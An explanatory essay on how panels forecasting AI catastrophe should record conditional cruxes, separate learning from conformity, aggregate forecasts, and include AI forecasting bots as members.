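"Yael" was the alias of a concerned participant in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg and colleagues report that Yael put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 22.9%, and gave a 31.5% chance that by the end of 2030 an evaluator would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% if that happened and fall to 19.4% if it didn't. Weighting the two by their chances gives back the starting figure:

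0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

Every possible future contains either a yes or a no to the crux, so a forecaster's probability of catastrophe today must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is.

The researchers asked for three of the numbers and used the rule to calculate the 19.4%, so the sum isn't evidence that Yael was coherent. But the rule is useful for finding mistakes, and Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 forecasts, 2% of the total, for incoherence.

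A forecaster whose expected change is zero can still expect their forecast to move. Yael expected hers to rise by 7.6 points or fall by 3.5, an average move of 4.8 points when weighted by probability. A forecaster whose number never changes while relevant news keeps arriving is ignoring some of it.

The rule also implies how much movement to expect. The product *p* × (1 − *p*) measures a forecaster's uncertainty, and is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in this product. Yael's uncertainty started at 0.177, and the crux would reduce it by about 0.0027 on average, or 1.5%. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). Across many questions, forecasters who move more than their uncertainty falls are overreacting, and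 those who move less are underreacting. A single forecast about 2100 can't show either, so a panel would have to run the test on its short-range questions.

Full agreement is no better a target. Once members have seen each other's forecasts, they can immediately give them the weight they deserve. If they keep moving toward the median for several more rounds without learning anything new, that is a sign that they underreacted at first or are conforming.

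### Small steps

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the four-year tournament in which the Good Judgment Project competed. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended either to re-enter their first forecast or to change it rarely and by large amounts.

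The tournament's forecasters got steady news about their questions, while a panel debating 2100 mostly hears arguments, so this finding is weaker evidence against panels that barely move than it first appears. The forecasters who took small steps did so partly because their first forecasts were good and left them less to correct. Their advantage came from those first forecasts, so telling a panel to move in small steps wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. And some news deserves a large step, as METR's November 2026 estimate of faster AI progress probably did.

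The finding still suggests rewarding short-range belief updaters. Karger and colleagues predicted in 2022 that these people, rather than long-range visionaries, would be the most useful in existential risk tournaments. They also proposed letting participants practise estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds.

### Telling four cases apart

The table sets out what organisers should see under each explanation for a panel's behaviour.

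| What to check | Bias | Justified persistence | Conformity | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members respond to | Very little, even arguments they call new and strong | New arguments, but few come up | The majority's number, with or without reasons | New arguments, including a minority's |
| Who moves most | Hardly anyone, informed or not | Hardly anyone, as all know the material | Those furthest from the middle, whatever they know | Those who knew least |
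| Near-term and conditional forecasts | May shift while the headline forecast stays put | Stay consistent with the headline | Lag behind the headline | Shift along with the headline |
| Confidence | Rises without accuracy | Changes little | Rises as the spread narrows, without accuracy | Rises only where accuracy does |
| Aggregate forecast on resolved questions | Misses an available gain | Changes little, with little to gain | Can get better or worse | Improves |

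No single row is enough to judge a panel. Conformity alone can improve the aggregate forecast if the forecasters who changed their minds started out less accurate than those who didn't. In the second row, a well-informed panel that hears nothing new looks much like a stubborn one.

The third row seems the most useful, because organisers can check it without waiting for 2100. Suppose a member puts the risk at 2% if AI shows dangerous abilities by 2030, 0.9% if it doesn't, and about 1% overall. After seeing the panel's median, the member raises the overall forecast to 5% but leaves the two conditional forecasts unchanged. A coherent overall forecast has to lie between the conditional ones, so the 5% hasn't come from a change in how the member thinks AI will develop. Someone who had learned something that justified 5% would have changed at least one of the conditional forecasts too.

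Organisers can test the first row by randomly assigning half the panel to see the others' reasons without numbers, and the other half to see the numbers without reasons. If only the people shown numbers change their forecasts, the panel is following the majority. If only the people shown reasons do, the panel is responding to the arguments. With a panel of 22, one question wouldn't show much, but the same people could repeat the experiment on dozens of short-range questions. Organisers could also use those questions to check whether confidence and accuracy rise together.

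### Cruxes as promises to move

When people record in advance what they would believe if a crux came true, others can later check whether they updated as they said they would. Without that record, almost any reaction can be made to look reasonable afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 would affect the risk from AI. Ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference, and both camps were split. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

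The best crux in the 2023 project was about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Counting two versions of the question, it was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The middle-ranked pair was Yael and "Blake", a skeptic who put the risk at 0.2%. Blake gave the crux a 15% chance of a yes, and would move to 0.22% on a yes or 0.196% on a no.

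| | Yael | Blake | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluator finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

A yes on the crux would widen this pair's disagreement, so all of the expected convergence comes from the chance of a no. The researchers combined the pair's two probabilities for the crux into 22% and calculated that the disagreement would shrink by an expected 5.35% on a logarithmic measure. Averaging the gaps in percentage points instead gives a reduction of about 4.5%.

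Even the expected gap depends on whose probabilities one uses. It is still 22.7 points by Yael's probabilities but 20.9 by Blake's, because Blake thinks a yes is less likely and so expects Yael's forecast to fall. A forecaster can coherently expect someone else to be persuaded, even though they can't coherently expect to be persuaded themselves.

One question can sometimes settle most of a large disagreement. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth and under 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so the answer would bring them almost completely together. The example is an exception to the Forecasting Research Institute's argument that people who disagree a lot probably won't find one question that settles much, because they would already disagree less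 if such a question existed. Unlike Alice and Bob, the real camps disagreed about what events would mean as well as how likely they were.

Resolving several cruxes could narrow the gap between forecasters more than resolving one. If ten unrelated cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of it. Related cruxes would close less, and participants in the 2023 project weren't asked how they would react to combinations. Karger and colleagues recommend choosing early-warning signs that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with each other.

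A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve yes at any time but no only at the deadline, and Yael shouldn't wait until then to update. If a yes were equally likely in every month from mid-2023 to the end of 2030, and none had come by the halfway point in early 2027, Yael should by then have lowered her forecast from 22.9% to about 21.5%. Checking such promises every year would test whether people make the small updates that their own numbers imply.

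At least one of the shorter-term cruxes, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, seems to have come true. The median skeptic gave it a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which should count on any ordinary reading. But hardly anyone had expected this to change their forecast much. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't. A skeptic who hasn't moved since is being consistent with their earlier forecasts, though it's odd that people who thought 2100 too soon for dangerous AI gave so little weight to a sign of fast progress.

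People also may not know how they will react. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered them during the project because politicians had started paying attention. Their answers also changed when they had longer to think. After about ten minutes, their median forecast if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events was 37%, well above where they started. After about an hour on a later version of the question, it was 17%, below where they started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Panels therefore shouldn't hold people to promises made in ten minutes. They should spend their time on a few cruxes, ask for both conditional forecasts directly, and let people revise their promises until the event happens.

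### Learning without losing independence

The easiest protection against herding is to collect a sealed first-round forecast from every member. Experiments on Estimize, the earnings forecasting website, are the best evidence that this works. Collecting forecasts this way duplicates some work, and members who have written a number down may feel bound to defend it. Organisers can reduce that pressure by keeping names off the first forecasts.

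Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, does something similar with a crowd whose members come and go. It hides the community's forecast when a question opens, and often scores people on the forecast they have in place when it reveals the number, so waiting to copy the crowd doesn't help that score. Forecasts made after the reveal are no longer independent, but the community forecast has stayed accurate, ranking among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. While the number is hidden, readers have no forecast to use, and early forecasters can't check theirs against the crowd's to catch a misread question.

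Members could also read one another's reasons before seeing any numbers. Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment suggests that this leads to fewer but better revisions. However, it takes much more time than reading a median, and it doesn't fully hide the numbers, because readers can roughly guess the estimate of someone who argues that humanity will almost certainly lose control of AI.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines several of these steps. Each person researches the question and answers it privately, giving a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses the differences, after which each person privately answers again. The organisers average the second answers, so the group doesn't have to agree.

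Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), with 76 people in eight groups who forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined answers almost always beat those of individuals, and the discussion round improved both. Some of the benefit came from clarifying ambiguous wording, which would help AI panels whose members picture different events when they read the same crux. But the protocol needs a facilitator and two full rounds, and because people see numbers and reasons together, researchers can't tell which caused a change. The reef questions also resolved soon enough to score, unlike many questions about AI risk.

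A panel can ask each member for two numbers. The first is their own impression, which is what they would believe from their own assessment of the arguments and evidence, giving no weight to what others conclude. The second is their all-things-considered view, which also takes into account that capable people disagree. A concerned researcher might say 30% and 15%. The panel should combine members' first numbers, because these add information it doesn't already have. A researcher who has to make a decision alone should act on the second.

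Forecasters in the 2023 project each gave one probability of catastrophe, so the headline numbers may mix their own impressions with judgments that also took other people's views into account. If the median skeptic's 0.12% was an own impression, it isn't surprising that a debate full of familiar arguments didn't change it. If it was meant to take everything into account, it gave almost no weight to the possibility that the other camp was right. Asking for both probabilities would have taken a few minutes. It isn't clear how well people can separate them, though, especially after years of absorbing their colleagues' opinions, and the case for asking for both rests more on the mathematics of double counting than on experiments.

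Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, gives forecasters feedback within days but risks rewarding them for guessing the consensus. Karger and colleagues argue that a forecaster's best strategy is still to work out the true answer if organisers randomly assign top forecasters to separate teams, reward each team for predicting the other's median and prevent collusion. Organisers could further reduce the risk by recording each person's own forecast separately from their prediction of others' forecasts.

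### A panel of six

Suppose six people forecast whether AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100. In the first round, they submit sealed forecasts, read one another's reasons with the numbers removed, and record their own impressions again. In the second round, they see everyone's numbers and give an all-things-considered view.

| Member | Sealed forecast | Own impression after reading reasons | All-things-considered view |
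|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Bo | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Chen | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Dina | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Emil | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Farah | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Mean** | 9.4% | 8.8% | 6.2% |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Bo doubled his forecast because Dina described a safety test he hadn't known about, and he also raised his forecast of similar test failures by 2028. Emil lowered his forecast because he realized from Ana's reasons that he had counted one route to catastrophe twice. Neither had seen any numbers, and each could name what had changed his mind, so these updates look like learning.

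Farah halved her forecast in the second round without hearing anything new. That may be sensible, since five informed people gave lower numbers than hers, but it gives the panel no new evidence. A report that gave only the first and last columns would show the mean falling by 3.3 points and the range shrinking from 0.5–30% to 1–15%, and readers might attribute this to a productive debate. The middle column shows that about four fifths of the fall in the mean came from deference. A report that gave only the median would show no change.

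The panel should publish all three columns, with a line from each member who moved explaining why. The headline forecast should combine the middle column, which includes what members learned but not their deference. The panel should also name the pooling rule, since here the choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds matters more than the discussion did. The last column could still be more accurate if the members who defer most tend to know least. Organisers can check this for short-range questions by scoring all three columns.

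They should also publish how members promise to update. Farah gives a 25% chance that an evaluator will find dangerous abilities in AI by 2030, and says her own impression would go to 45% if that happens and 25% if it doesn't. Ana gives the finding a 5% chance, and would go from 0.5% to 5% if it happens and to about 0.26% if it doesn't. Both sets of numbers are coherent. If the evaluator does find dangerous abilities and Ana stays at 0.5%, readers will know that she owes them an explanation.

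### AI forecasters as extra members

AI forecasting bots can now fill some seats on a panel. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual people still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone together.

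The team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points. On the platform's logarithmic scoring, that means it typically gave about 11% less probability to what happened. Shared errors could explain why the larger team did no better, but for it to do worse, the extra bots must also have been less accurate or biased in a common direction. A panel can avoid this problem by choosing bots with good track records, but no such records exist for forecasts of extinction.

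Results on another test are similar but disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes the gap on the institute's own benchmark as closing. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that the superforecasters' answers there are two years old, and that newer models have answered none of the same questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. Metaculus avoided the problem of mismatched questions by having both teams forecast the same ones, and it also found near parity.

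Independence is a bigger worry than accuracy with AI forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that the institute itself found a correlation of 0.994 between forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the market prices it was shown. Such a forecaster may be accurate, but it adds almost nothing to a panel that can already look up the prices. An AI forecaster that searches the web may also find the panel's published forecasts, so organisers would have to control what it can read to keep its first forecast independent.

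AI members may also be weak on the questions where a risk panel most needs help. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to still thought AI forecasters were worse at these questions than top superforecasters. AI forecasters, like people, have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best AI and human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If a panel already tends to underestimate AI progress, adding AI members with the same tendency would make the error look better supported.

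AI members do have one advantage over people, who can't forget a median they have seen: organisers can run the same AI forecaster many times from the same starting point. They could show one copy the panel's reasons, another its median and a third nothing, and measure how far each kind of information moves the forecast. AI members can also answer hundreds of conditional questions cheaply, including the combinations of cruxes that the 2023 project left out. Alexander reports that the institute is testing how well they predict the effects of a single change. It uses the strategy game *Freeciv*, which researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing altered. Until such tests show how far to trust AI members, a panel should list their forecasts separately and publish the aggregate with and without them.
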